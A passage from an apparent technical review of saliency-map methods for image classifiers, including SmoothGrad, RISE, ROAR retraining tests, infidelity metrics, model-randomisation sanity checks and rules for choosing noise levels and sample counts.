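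$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is 150, however many patches the image has.

If the prediction never changes, 22 runs are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify that no addition changes the prediction, but some additions still could. The rate of unchanged predictions mostly reflects large additions, because there are far more ways to add many patches than few. With 49 of 196 patches selected and $r=10$, about 93% of the random additions contain exactly ten patches. A single patch could therefore change the prediction by itself even when the rate is near 1.

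On the vision models, explanations from LIME and SHAP (a method that estimates Shapley values) had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods. All of them did better than a random selection.

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Their theorem only partly explains this. It shows that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower limit on the rate by $\lambda$, but it assumes that smoothing leaves the classifier's margin unchanged. If each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the leading class's margin, smoothing multiplies both the margin and every change in it by $\lambda$, so the prediction changes in the same cases as before.

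RISE uses random masks to produce a map and leaves the classifier unchanged. Multiplicative smoothing uses them to change the classifier, while Jin and colleagues use them to test a selection of patches already made by another method, which could be RISE. But even a perfect stability rate wouldn't show that the RISE map itself would hold up if the pixels were changed or the model were retrained.

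The two uses of masks are mathematically linked. With independent hard-edged cells and a keep probability of 0.5, the average masked score in RISE is the smoothed score $\tilde f(x)$. Hiding a cell lowers this score by half the cell's Banzhaf value, which equals the cell's RISE value minus the average score. RISE therefore describes a smoothed version of the model, as SmoothGrad does. Whether this makes RISE maps more stable across training runs or under attack remains unknown, because Ye and Farnia, Levine and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues did not include RISE in their experiments.

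## Does smoothing make a map less faithful to the model?

Smoothing moves a map away from the raw gradient whenever the gradient varies between nearby images. That alone doesn't make the map less faithful, because people use the word for at least three different properties:

- how close the map is to the raw gradient
- how well the map ranks the pixels that the model relies on
- whether the map changes when the model changes

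A map can have one of these properties without the others. If smoothing only shrinks a map's values, the result is far from the raw gradient but ranks the pixels in the same order. The raw gradient is at distance zero from itself but misses saturated pixels. An edge detector may rank an object's pixels highly, but it returns the same map for every model. The fidelity error, which rose with the noise level in Ye and Farnia's experiments, therefore measures only the first property.

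The same is true of a newer analysis by Mehrpanah and colleagues, who describe an inherent trade-off between simple maps and faithful ones. They treat a smoothing method as replacing the network with a smoother surrogate, which for SmoothGrad is the blurred score. They measure complexity by the surrogate's expected frequency, which is roughly how fast it varies on average. They measure faithfulness by the gap between that frequency and the network's.

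These definitions make the trade-off unavoidable because every unit of complexity that smoothing removes adds a unit to the gap, whether or not the ranking of the pixels changes. If the network's expected frequency is 100 and the surrogate's is 60, the gap is 40. Lowering the surrogate's to 30 raises the gap to 70. A small gap doesn't prove faithfulness, since two networks that rely on opposite halves of an image could have the same expected frequency. The gap is useful as a measure of how much fast variation the smoothing removed.

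### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Deletion scores test the ranking more directly, but the class probability can fall either because the removed pixels mattered or because the network has never seen images with holes in them. To separate the two effects, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet50 trained on images altered the same way reached 63.5%. Only about a sixth of the original fall therefore came from losing information that retraining couldn't make up for.

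Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds the retraining into the test:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

In this test, lower accuracy means a better ranking. The experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), and included a reverse test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the lowest 10%, so one table can show both ends of each ranking. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101.

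| Accuracy after retraining (%) | Birdsnap, highest 10% kept | Birdsnap, lowest 10% kept | Food-101, highest 10% kept | Food-101, lowest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 37.2 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Raw gradient | 57.5 | 56.1 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3 | 12.4 | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 55.0 | 9.2 | 74.2 | 15.7 |

The pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank lowest are nearly useless for recognising birds, as they should be in a faithful map. But a network given only the 10% of pixels that plain SmoothGrad ranks lowest is almost as accurate as one given the whole photograph. Hooker and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is less accurate than a random ranking and often worse than a single gradient.

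The columns for the highest 10% suggest a different explanation, that the researchers ranked the pixels by signed derivative. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking are about equally informative, as one would expect if strongly positive derivatives came first, near-zero ones in the middle, and strongly negative ones last. In their supplement, the researchers describe squaring as equivalent to taking absolute values before ranking, which also implies a signed ranking. With such a ranking, removing the "top" 90% would leave the pixels with the most negative derivatives, to which the score responds strongly.

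Smilkov and colleagues display absolute values for ImageNet, so the benchmark didn't test the map that most people look at. For a single gradient, squaring before ranking moved the result from worse than random to slightly better than random. These results don't show what squaring the finished SmoothGrad average would do. But keeping 10% of the pixels from either end of its ranking preserved more accuracy than keeping 10% from the same end of the raw gradient's ranking, which hints that averaging improved the ranking by absolute value.

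*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) cautions that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Those positions depend on the derivative of a class score, so they might reveal the class even if the remaining pixels didn't. Training a network on the positions alone would show how large this effect is.

The success of the squared versions also needs a better control. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods, like the random ranking, remove pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can often make up for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing object. Removing random patches of about the same size as the regions the squared versions remove would show how much of the difference between 12.4% and 38.1% comes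 from the compact shape of those regions rather than from information about the model.

### Information in the image, or reliance by the model?

ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their demonstration on artificial data shows why this doesn't always follow.

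They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried signal about the label, and fitted a least-squares model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone. They take this as evidence that tests without retraining can wrongly give a bad ranking a good score.

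But all 16 features share the same random noise, which is ten times as strong as the signal. A least-squares model therefore gives weight to the 12 uninformative features in order to subtract the noise from the other four. When those 12 are removed, the model can no longer subtract the noise, and its accuracy falls. The early fall in accuracy correctly measured this model's dependence on them. Retraining produces a different model, which cancels the noise using the four remaining features.

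ROAR therefore tests which pixels carry information about the label that other pixels don't. Someone who wants to know why a network made a particular prediction needs to test that same network, even though the altered images will differ from its training images.

### Does the map predict changes in the score?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, keep the original network and ask how well a map predicts its response. If $I$ is a change subtracted from the image, a map $\Phi$ predicts that the score will fall by $I\cdot\Phi$. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

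$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi-\big(S_c(x)-S_c(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big].$$

The best map depends on how one changes the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that when $I$ changes one pixel by a vanishingly small amount, the best map approaches the raw gradient. For larger random changes, the best map comes from a least-squares fit to the score changes. If $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slopes of that fit are exactly the SmoothGrad map at the same $\sigma$, for the same reason that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree. Each map is the best linear prediction for changes of a certain size, so neither is more faithful in general.

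The score with the fast wave, $x+0.01\sin(200x)$, shows how much this matters. At a brightness where the raw gradient is 3, SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ gives 1. The table shows the typical error in the predicted score change, which is the square root of the infidelity:

| Typical change in brightness | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

The raw gradient's error is about 40 times smaller than SmoothGrad's for tiny changes, but about 30 times larger for changes of a tenth of the range. People looking at a heatmap usually want to know about changes they could see, which favours SmoothGrad in this example.

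Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing can lower infidelity when the changes are of another kind. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps around the image. $C_1$ is small if the score responds to the change $I$ in much the same way on all the noisy copies, compared with the errors of the individual maps. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors cancel when averaged. With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.5$, smoothing cuts infidelity by at least 37%. The theorem as printed allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but the factor turns negative above 1/4, so the guarantee only makes sense below that.

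In their experiments, they averaged maps over 200 noisy copies of each image, using uniform rather than Gaussian noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. They measured infidelity and maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map when every pixel value moves by at most 0.1. They rescaled the maps before both measurements, so shrinkage can't explain the results. Each number is an average over 50 images, and lower is better for both measures.

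| Gradient maps | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed | Lowest infidelity of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, multiplied by the image | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by the image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by the image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

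In Yeh and colleagues' table, smoothing didn't change the sensitivity of the CIFAR-10 gradients, and the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet stayed at 0.15. These results contradict their statement that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. For ImageNet, it is fair to conclude that smoothing halved the gradient map's sensitivity without measurably increasing its infidelity. A map that they computed specifically to minimise infidelity scored six times lower on that measure, so both the raw and the smoothed gradient were poor predictors of what happens when a square of the image is removed.

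A small test with people supports the same conclusion. Yeh and colleagues put a photograph of a bird or frog in one half of an image and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the photograph and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which half each network used. They were right 47% of the time with raw gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 88% with the map that minimises infidelity. With 32 guesses per method, the first two differ by a single guess, and neither is better than chance. SmoothGrad had reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still couldn't tell which half the network used.

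### Why these results differ

ROAR and infidelity can rank the same methods differently because almost everything about the two tests is different:

| Test | Network | Alteration | Map | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Retrained | Top-ranked pixels become the average colour | Signed average, 15 copies | Worse |
| ROAR | Retrained | Same | Average of squares, 15 copies | Much better |
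| Infidelity, MNIST | Original | Image replaced by a noisy baseline | Signed average, 200 copies | Better |
| Infidelity, ImageNet | Original | Random squares become zero | Signed average times image, 200 copies | Almost none |

The treatment of the sign probably matters most. Keeping the sign helps on the infidelity metric, since a negative derivative correctly predicts that the score will rise when the pixel darkens. In ROAR, however, it puts influential pixels with negative derivatives at the bottom of the ranking. Squaring removes the sign, so SmoothGrad-Squared can rank pixels by influence but can't predict the direction of a change.

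*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tests whether explanations follow known trends. It includes a third version, squared SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients, which stayed faithful as the experimenters made the model more complex. Integrated Gradients alone and occlusion did too, while LIME lost faithfulness as the data became more complex. The result for the third version agrees with Hooker and colleagues about squaring, but it is not evidence that the plain average is faithful.

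Even the same method can get different scores on the same test. Three groups of researchers report mean deletion scores for RISE on ResNet50 that range from 0.099 to 0.174, with the highest coming from the pixel-removal tests by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour. In the original paper, RISE led LIME by only 0.014. Comparing deletion scores from different papers therefore gives very little evidence about which method is better.

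### Does the map change when the model changes?

A saliency map can't explain a network if it would look the same for every other network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests for this in two ways, one of which is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones, step by step, starting at the output and working down. In Inception v3, this changed the raw gradient map but not the Guided Backpropagation map.

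The other test shuffles the labels of the training images. The researchers trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, although their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad both passed the test, because their maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels.

Yeh and colleagues give numbers for a milder version, in which they randomised only the last layer of ResNet50. They report the rank correlation between the maps before and after, so lower is better:

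| Rank correlation | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Smoothing made little difference. The maps compared here were probably multiplied by the image, since Yeh and colleagues used unmultiplied maps only for MNIST. The shared image would make the maps correlate whatever the weights were, so the high values in the second row don't necessarily mean that the gradients are insensitive to the last layer.

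A map can pass such a test without explaining anything. Random numbers that depend on the weights, for example, would pass easily. A recognisable picture also doesn't show that training had any effect. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives the example of an untrained network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLU units and a sum. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a flat area, these units are all in the same state, so the derivative is the same everywhere. At an edge, different units are active, so the derivative changes. The SmoothGrad map of this network therefore looks like the output of an edge detector.

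### Two networks that compute the same thing

The reverse test is to change the numbers without changing what the model computes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, so that black is −1 and white is 0. To cancel the shift $m=-1$, they changed each bias in the first layer from $b$ to

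$$b-w\cdot m,$$

where $w$ contains the unit's weights. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the scores and the gradients are identical.

SmoothGrad gave both networks the same raw gradient average, because each noisy copy has the same gradient in both. But when Kindermans and colleagues smoothed the product of gradient and image, the two maps differed. The black background is 0 in the first set of pixel values, so it vanishes from the product. In the second set, the white digit is 0 and vanishes instead, while the background appears. Smoothed Integrated Gradients failed in the same way with a baseline of all zeros, but passed with a black baseline, which shifts with the image. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad inherits this sensitivity from the method it smooths.

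Kindermans and colleagues didn't test RISE, but its formula shows that the original version would fail their test, because it sets hidden pixels to zero, which is black for the first network and white for the second. The fix is to choose a fill colour and convert it to the values each network expects.

### When maps of different networks become more alike

The most direct argument that smoothing hides the model comes from *SAM*, by Bansal and colleagues. For 1,735 photographs, they compared an ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps with the raw gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. Before smoothing, the two ResNet50s' maps had an average similarity (SSIM) of 0.239. As the researchers increased the number of noisy copies to 800, the similarity rose by a factor of up to 1.4, to about 0.33. They warn that smoothing could mislead users by making the explanations of two completely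 different classifiers look alike. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites Bansal and colleagues for the claim that this kind of averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness.

However, part of the rise can't be lost information, because at a fixed noise level extra copies only reduce sampling error. By the earlier estimate for ResNet50, two independent maps have an SSIM of about 0.69 with 50 copies and 0.97 with 800. Removing that much random error should increase a map's correlation with any other fixed map by a factor of about

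$$\sqrt{0.97/0.69}\approx1.19.$$

The two networks also have the same architecture and both classify all the photographs correctly, so they probably have something in common for smoothing to uncover. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that SmoothGrad followed by a threshold could sometimes bring out important features from an ordinary network, such as the head and neck of a bird. This finding is based on judging a few examples by eye, but it fits the idea of a shared signal under the noise.

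Smoothing can remove a real difference between networks. Suppose one network's score is $x$ and another's is $x+0.01\sin(200x)$. Their SmoothGrad maps are identical at $\sigma=0.1$, which is correct for input changes of that size. But the second network reacts differently to tiny changes, and adversarial training is meant to remove this kind of difference. The smoothed maps would therefore mislead anyone who used them to judge which network was more robust.

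At a similarity of 0.33, the maps still differ greatly. Greater similarity also isn't evidence of faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation raised the similarity to 0.377, more than SmoothGrad did, even though its maps barely depend on the weights. The 1.4 most likely means that smoothing uncovered a signal the networks share and also hid some of the fast variation that separates them. *SAM* doesn't measure how much each effect contributed to the rise.

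### RISE and tests that resemble it

RISE doesn't smooth another method's output, so it has no raw map to stay close to. Its masks limit how faithful its map can be, because they blur it. If the network relied entirely on a marker 10 pixels wide, the marker would fill only about 5% of the bright blob around it, and the network would ignore most of the bright pixels.

Masked images are also unlike anything in the training data, and the random-removal experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how badly a network can cope with missing pixels. That experiment removed 90% of the pixels individually, whereas RISE hides about half the image in large, soft cells, so RISE's masks probably do less damage. Nobody knows how much of the variation in RISE's masked scores comes from missing evidence and how much from the network's reaction to the grey areas.

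Computing deletion and insertion scores also requires running the network on incomplete images. Covert and colleagues warn about the advantage of a shared fill value, but both scores may also favour smooth maps in general. Using a RISE map removes or restores compact regions, whereas using a gradient map restores single pixels, which don't resemble anything in a photograph. This could help explain why SmoothGrad's average insertion score on the ordinary ResNet50 in *SAM* was less than a third of LIME's.

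RISE also led on insertion in its original tests, which used a blurred fill, so that lead didn't depend on sharing a fill value with the test, although both RISE and the test still involved hiding regions. The planted blue dots that D-RISE highlighted are better evidence, because checking the map against them doesn't require a removal score. A map of a network's reactions to half-hidden photographs is also faithful to how the network behaves on those photographs, but it is still unclear whether the same pixels matter when the whole photograph is visible.

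ROAR would test RISE without relying on a network that wasn't trained on altered images, but Hooker and colleagues didn't include RISE. With 8,000 masks per image, mapping ImageNet's training set would take about 10 billion model runs. Birdsnap has fewer than 50,000 images, so mapping it would take about 400 million runs, a sixth as many as Sakowicz used to compare RISE with its polygon variant.

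### Can a filter do the same job?

Muzellec and colleagues' filter, FORGrad, works on a single gradient map and needs no noisy copies. It splits the map into waves of different spatial frequencies and discards those above a cut-off, which they tune for each architecture. They report that the filter consistently improved existing gradient-based methods, enough to compete with slower methods that use only the model's outputs.

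If a change to the image is smooth, meaning that it contains only waves below the filter's cut-off, the filtered gradient predicts the same change in the score as the full gradient. The discarded waves don't affect this prediction, because when two waves of different frequencies are multiplied, their product sums to zero over the image. For fine-grained changes, the filtered gradient predicts no effect, even if the network responds to them. A network with the chessboard weights that SmoothGrad preserves would respond to such changes.

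Filtering can reduce random error about as well as SmoothGrad does. Averaging a 7 × 7 neighbourhood in one map combines 49 values, and if their errors are independent, this reduces the error as much as averaging the maps from 49 noisy copies of the image. The filter needs one backward pass instead of 49, but it works only where the true saliency is about the same across the neighbourhood, so it blurs the map near thin objects.

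Muzellec and colleagues judge maps by insertion minus deletion, and a filtered map may score higher simply because the regions removed and restored are more compact. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to a SmoothGrad map, a raw gradient map and a map of random numbers, then measure how well each predicts the model's score under image changes that aren't all smooth. If SmoothGrad lost its lead over the raw gradient after filtering, most of its benefit would come from reducing fine detail, which a filter can do with far less computation.

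## Can the settings be chosen by rule instead of by eye?

People who choose a noise level by looking at the maps tend to keep the one that looks right, which is usually one that highlights what they already expected. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn of this temptation. Suppose each map has a 10% chance of highlighting the object for reasons unrelated to the model. If the results were independent, a user who tried ten settings would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one such map. Maps at neighbouring settings resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but it grows with every setting the user tries.

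Researchers still choose the settings by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* sets the noise to between 5% and 20% of the pixel range and uses about 50 noisy copies, based on a figure of example maps and the advice of Smilkov and colleagues. Several proposed rules would remove the need for the user to choose.

### Keeping the noise inside the pixel range

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often SmoothGrad's noise produces impossible pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet images, noise at 20% of the range pushed 12.6% of the values outside it. They blame these values for the speckle that remains when the number of copies is large, and their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level to prevent it:

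$$\sigma_i=\frac{\min(x_i-x_{min},\;x_{max}-x_i)}{\sqrt2\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}.$$

The numerator is the pixel's distance to the nearer end of the range, and $c$ is the share of noisy values that should stay inside. Zhou and colleagues recommend $c=0.95$, which makes the denominator 2.24. Keeping 95% of a Gaussian within equal distances on both sides takes only 1.96, so the printed formula is stricter than they intended. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it gives:

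| Pixel brightness | SmoothGrad $\sigma$ | Values out of range | AdaptGrad $\sigma$ | Values out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 46% | 0.009 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 11% | 0.112 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.223 | 2.5% |

AdaptGrad adds no noise to a black pixel, although the pixel's derivative can still vary because other pixels change. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so AdaptGrad should return a map close to the raw gradient for these images. The results fit this on a test of whether a map stays the same when every input shifts by a constant. On MNIST, the raw gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625.

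The rule also makes the amount of smoothing depend on a pixel's brightness, which has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a score depends on two pixels, with brightness 0.02 and 0.5, in the same way, through the slow wave $x+0.1\sin(20x)$. SmoothGrad at $\sigma=0.2$ gives both pixels a value of 1. AdaptGrad gives the dark pixel 2.8 and the grey one 1, because the noise it adds to the dark pixel, 0.009, is too weak to remove the wave.

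Zhou and colleagues tested AdaptGrad mainly on sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the saliency. AdaptGrad scored higher than SmoothGrad in all 15 comparisons, across three networks and five underlying methods. With plain gradients on VGG16, for example, sparseness was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. But a map with one bright pixel in a random place would score higher still, and Zhou and colleagues concede that such metrics measure an explanation's quality only indirectly.

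AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. Its average $\sigma$ is about 0.11 if brightness values are spread evenly, compared with SmoothGrad's 0.2. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the difference came from staying in range or from adding less noise. A better control would keep $\sigma$ at 0.2 and redraw any value that leaves the range. The user still has to choose $c$, a choice Zhou and colleagues call "empirical".

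### Matching the noise to the model

Mehrpanah and colleagues choose the noise level for SmoothGrad-Squared from the model's response. Since each noise level lets through a band of frequencies, they look for the level whose band has the highest cosine similarity with the strengths of the model's own waves. In practice, the rule works like this:

1. Increase the noise until the network's predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes, stops rising. This level becomes 1 on the scale.
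2. Compute SmoothGrad-Squared maps at several levels between 0 and 1, blending the image with noise instead of adding noise to it.
3. Add up each map's values, multiply the sum by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and keep the level with the largest product.

The factor $\sigma^{5/2}$ comes from a calculation for a single pixel, and for a single pixel with added noise the rule doesn't work. Write $h$ for the squared gradient. Then

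$$\sigma\,\mathbb E_\epsilon[h(x+\epsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int h(x+\epsilon)\,e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,d\epsilon.$$

Since $h$ is never negative and the exponential grows with $\sigma$, the right-hand side can only grow. Multiplying by another $\sigma^{3/2}$ makes it grow faster, so the rule always selects the strongest noise available, for any model. Mehrpanah and colleagues expect a peak because their formula for squared gradients predicts one, but that formula fails when the gradient varies between copies. For a wave of frequency $k$, it puts the peak at $\sigma=0.79/k$.

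In a real image, noise in the other pixels can shrink a pixel's gradient, and blending makes the image fade. The peaks found on ImageNet may therefore mark the point where the network stops responding to the image.

Their second proposal, SpectralLens, averages the SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one level. The user must still decide where the range ends, and this can change the ranking. For the earlier score $x_A+0.5\cos(4(x_B-0.5))$, pixel A always has a squared value of 1. Pixel B averages 0.60 and ranks second if the noise levels run from 0 to 0.2, but averages 1.22 and ranks first if they run to 0.4. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the end of the range with the entropy rule, partly because maps looked worse beyond it, so this choice still relies partly on judging maps by eye.

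They compared both proposals with a fixed noise level of 10% of the range. Lower deletion scores are better:

| Deletion score on ImageNet | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, fixed noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, noise chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Both proposals helped on the transformer and hurt on ResNet50. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the per-image rule gives consistency without compromising performance, but the deletion results on ResNet50 contradict this.

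### Searching for the best score

A more direct approach is to try several noise levels on each image and keep the one whose map scores best. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) call this adaptive noising in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. The search starts with $\sigma$ at the average absolute pixel value of the image. It tries a level 0.1 higher and, if the score gets worse, a level 0.1 lower. When neither helps, it shortens the step by 10%. It stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if shortening the step repeatedly brings no improvement.

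They used the search with SmoothTaylor, which multiplies each derivative by the difference between the image and the noisy copy $z=x+\epsilon$ before averaging:

$$\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i-z_i^{(r)}\big)\frac{\partial S_c(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

This makes the map measure curvature instead of slope, because by Stein's lemma the average approaches $-\sigma^2$ times the second derivative of the blurred score. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the exact map is zero everywhere. With a limited number of copies, the map then contains only sampling error, but that error is proportional to the weights, so its absolute values can still resemble a sensible map. The tests therefore don't measure how well the search would work with plain SmoothGrad.

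Goh and colleagues ran the search with two scores on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 150 copies per map. For the perturbation score, they replaced the 30 most salient 15 × 15 squares with random values, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the model's score. The roughness score is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels at several image sizes. Lower is better for both.

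| Noise level | Perturbation, DenseNet121 | Roughness, DenseNet121 | Perturbation, ResNet152 | Roughness, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 21.19 | 1.24 | 20.79 | 1.16 |
| Tuned for perturbation | 19.55 | 1.14 | 19.30 | 1.05 |
| Tuned for roughness | 22.14 | 0.99 | 22.52 | 0.85 |

Tuning the settings to minimize roughness gave the smoothest maps but the worst perturbation scores. A user who picks the smoothest map by eye may also get one that scores poorly on perturbation tests.

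The improvement from tuning for perturbation is hard to interpret because Goh and colleagues tuned and evaluated on the same score. Both the map and the replacement squares are random, so repeating the test at one noise level would give a range of scores. The lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The gain of 1.64 on DenseNet121 could therefore be due entirely to chance if repeated scores for one image had a standard deviation of 0.9, on a scale that runs to about 30. Goh and colleagues don't report this standard deviation.

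Scoring the chosen map again with fresh random squares would remove part of the luck, and recomputing the map with fresh noise would remove the rest. The noise level would still be tuned to that particular test, so showing faithfulness in general requires a different test, such as infidelity. The tuned maps were also smoother than those at a fixed noise level of 0.3. That comparison isn't circular, but the DenseNet121 maps at a fixed level of 0.7 were about as smooth (1.15) as the tuned ones.

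Tuning for perturbation also takes a lot of computation. Goh and colleagues tried 50 random replacements for each of the 30 squares, so scoring one map took 1,500 model runs. A search could score up to 41 maps, so one image could need the gradient computations plus about 61,500 runs, more than seven times RISE's 8,000.

### The strongest noise the classifier tolerates

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes a rule for choosing the noise level $\sigma$ in a related method, Reveal-IG. The rule uses only the classifier's confidence, so the map's appearance and score can't influence the choice. For each image, a binary search between 1/256 and 1 finds the largest $\sigma$ at which the average confidence over 10 noisy copies is at least 95% of the confidence on the original image. Eight halvings narrow the answer to within 1/256. With 10 model runs per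 halving, the search needs about 80 in total.

Ten copies are too few for such a narrow margin. If the confidence varies by 0.1 from copy to copy, the average has an error of about 0.03, so a new seed could lead to a different noise level. The rule also tends to give strong noise for very confident classifiers, even if the user wants to know about small changes to the image.

The study didn't apply this rule to SmoothGrad, a competing method, but ran it with Captum's default settings, which average only five copies. Beating SmoothGrad at those settings is weak evidence that a method would beat a carefully configured version.

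The only evidence for each of these noise-level rules appears to come from the researchers who proposed it.

### Masks at several scales

RISE users must similarly choose a cell size, and one solution is again to combine several scales. In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid), which replaces RISE's square cells with segments of the image. According to Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, MFPP segments the image several times, from coarse to fine, and draws random masks that hide some segments at each scale. It then scores and averages the masks as RISE does.

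The earlier example of an object that fills one coarse cell or four fine ones shows why this can help. If any part of the object is enough for a high score, the object stands out by 0.40 on the coarse grid and by 0.05 on the fine one. In a map that weights both scales equally, it stands out by about 0.23. That is weaker than the best single scale, but the user doesn't need to know the object's size in advance.

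*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* notes that MFPP needs new masks for every image, because the segments depend on the image. RISE can reuse one set for all images. MFPP's segments also follow edges in the photograph, so a sharp outline in its map may come from the segmentation, just as multiplying a map by the photograph can add the photograph's outlines. The user still has to choose the segmentation method and the number of scales.

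Sakowicz's irregular polygons avoid this problem because they ignore the content of the image. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* reports that the polygons improved insertion and deletion scores modestly in every configuration, with larger gains for images containing several objects of the same class. They improved pointing game scores only when the hidden regions were large. They also add two settings, the number of random polygon layouts and the strength of the blur that softens the edges.

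### When to stop adding samples

The number of samples is easier to choose by rule, because more samples always reduce sampling error. Mehrpanah and colleagues sampled until the estimate changed by 0.005 or less, which took an average of 256 samples per image. They capped RISE at 8,000 masks.

Such a rule can stop far too early. At a keep probability of 0.5, each RISE mask contributes between 0 and 2 to a pixel's value, so the $n$-th mask changes the average by at most $2/n$. If the user checks after every mask, the change is always below 0.005 after 400 masks, even if the map is still mostly noise. In the earlier example with a mean score of 0.5, the typical error at that point is 0.029, nearly six times the tolerance.

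Comparing independent runs, as Brunke and colleagues did, measures the error itself. A relative version of their test is easy to compute from a single run. Split the samples into two halves and make a map from each, $A$ and $B$. The final map is $(A+B)/2$, and half the difference between the two has the same typical size as the error in the final map. The relative error is therefore about

$$D=\frac{\text{root mean square of }(A-B)/2}{\text{standard deviation of }(A+B)/2\text{ across pixels}}.$$

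Two complete maps from different seeds should then have a correlation of about $1-D^2$. A user who wants a correlation of 0.99 can stop when $D$ falls to 0.1. It is best to check only each time the number of samples doubles, because checking more often makes the run more likely to end early by chance. For RISE, subtracting the average score first prevents differences in overall brightness from inflating $D$.

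### What a report of a map should contain

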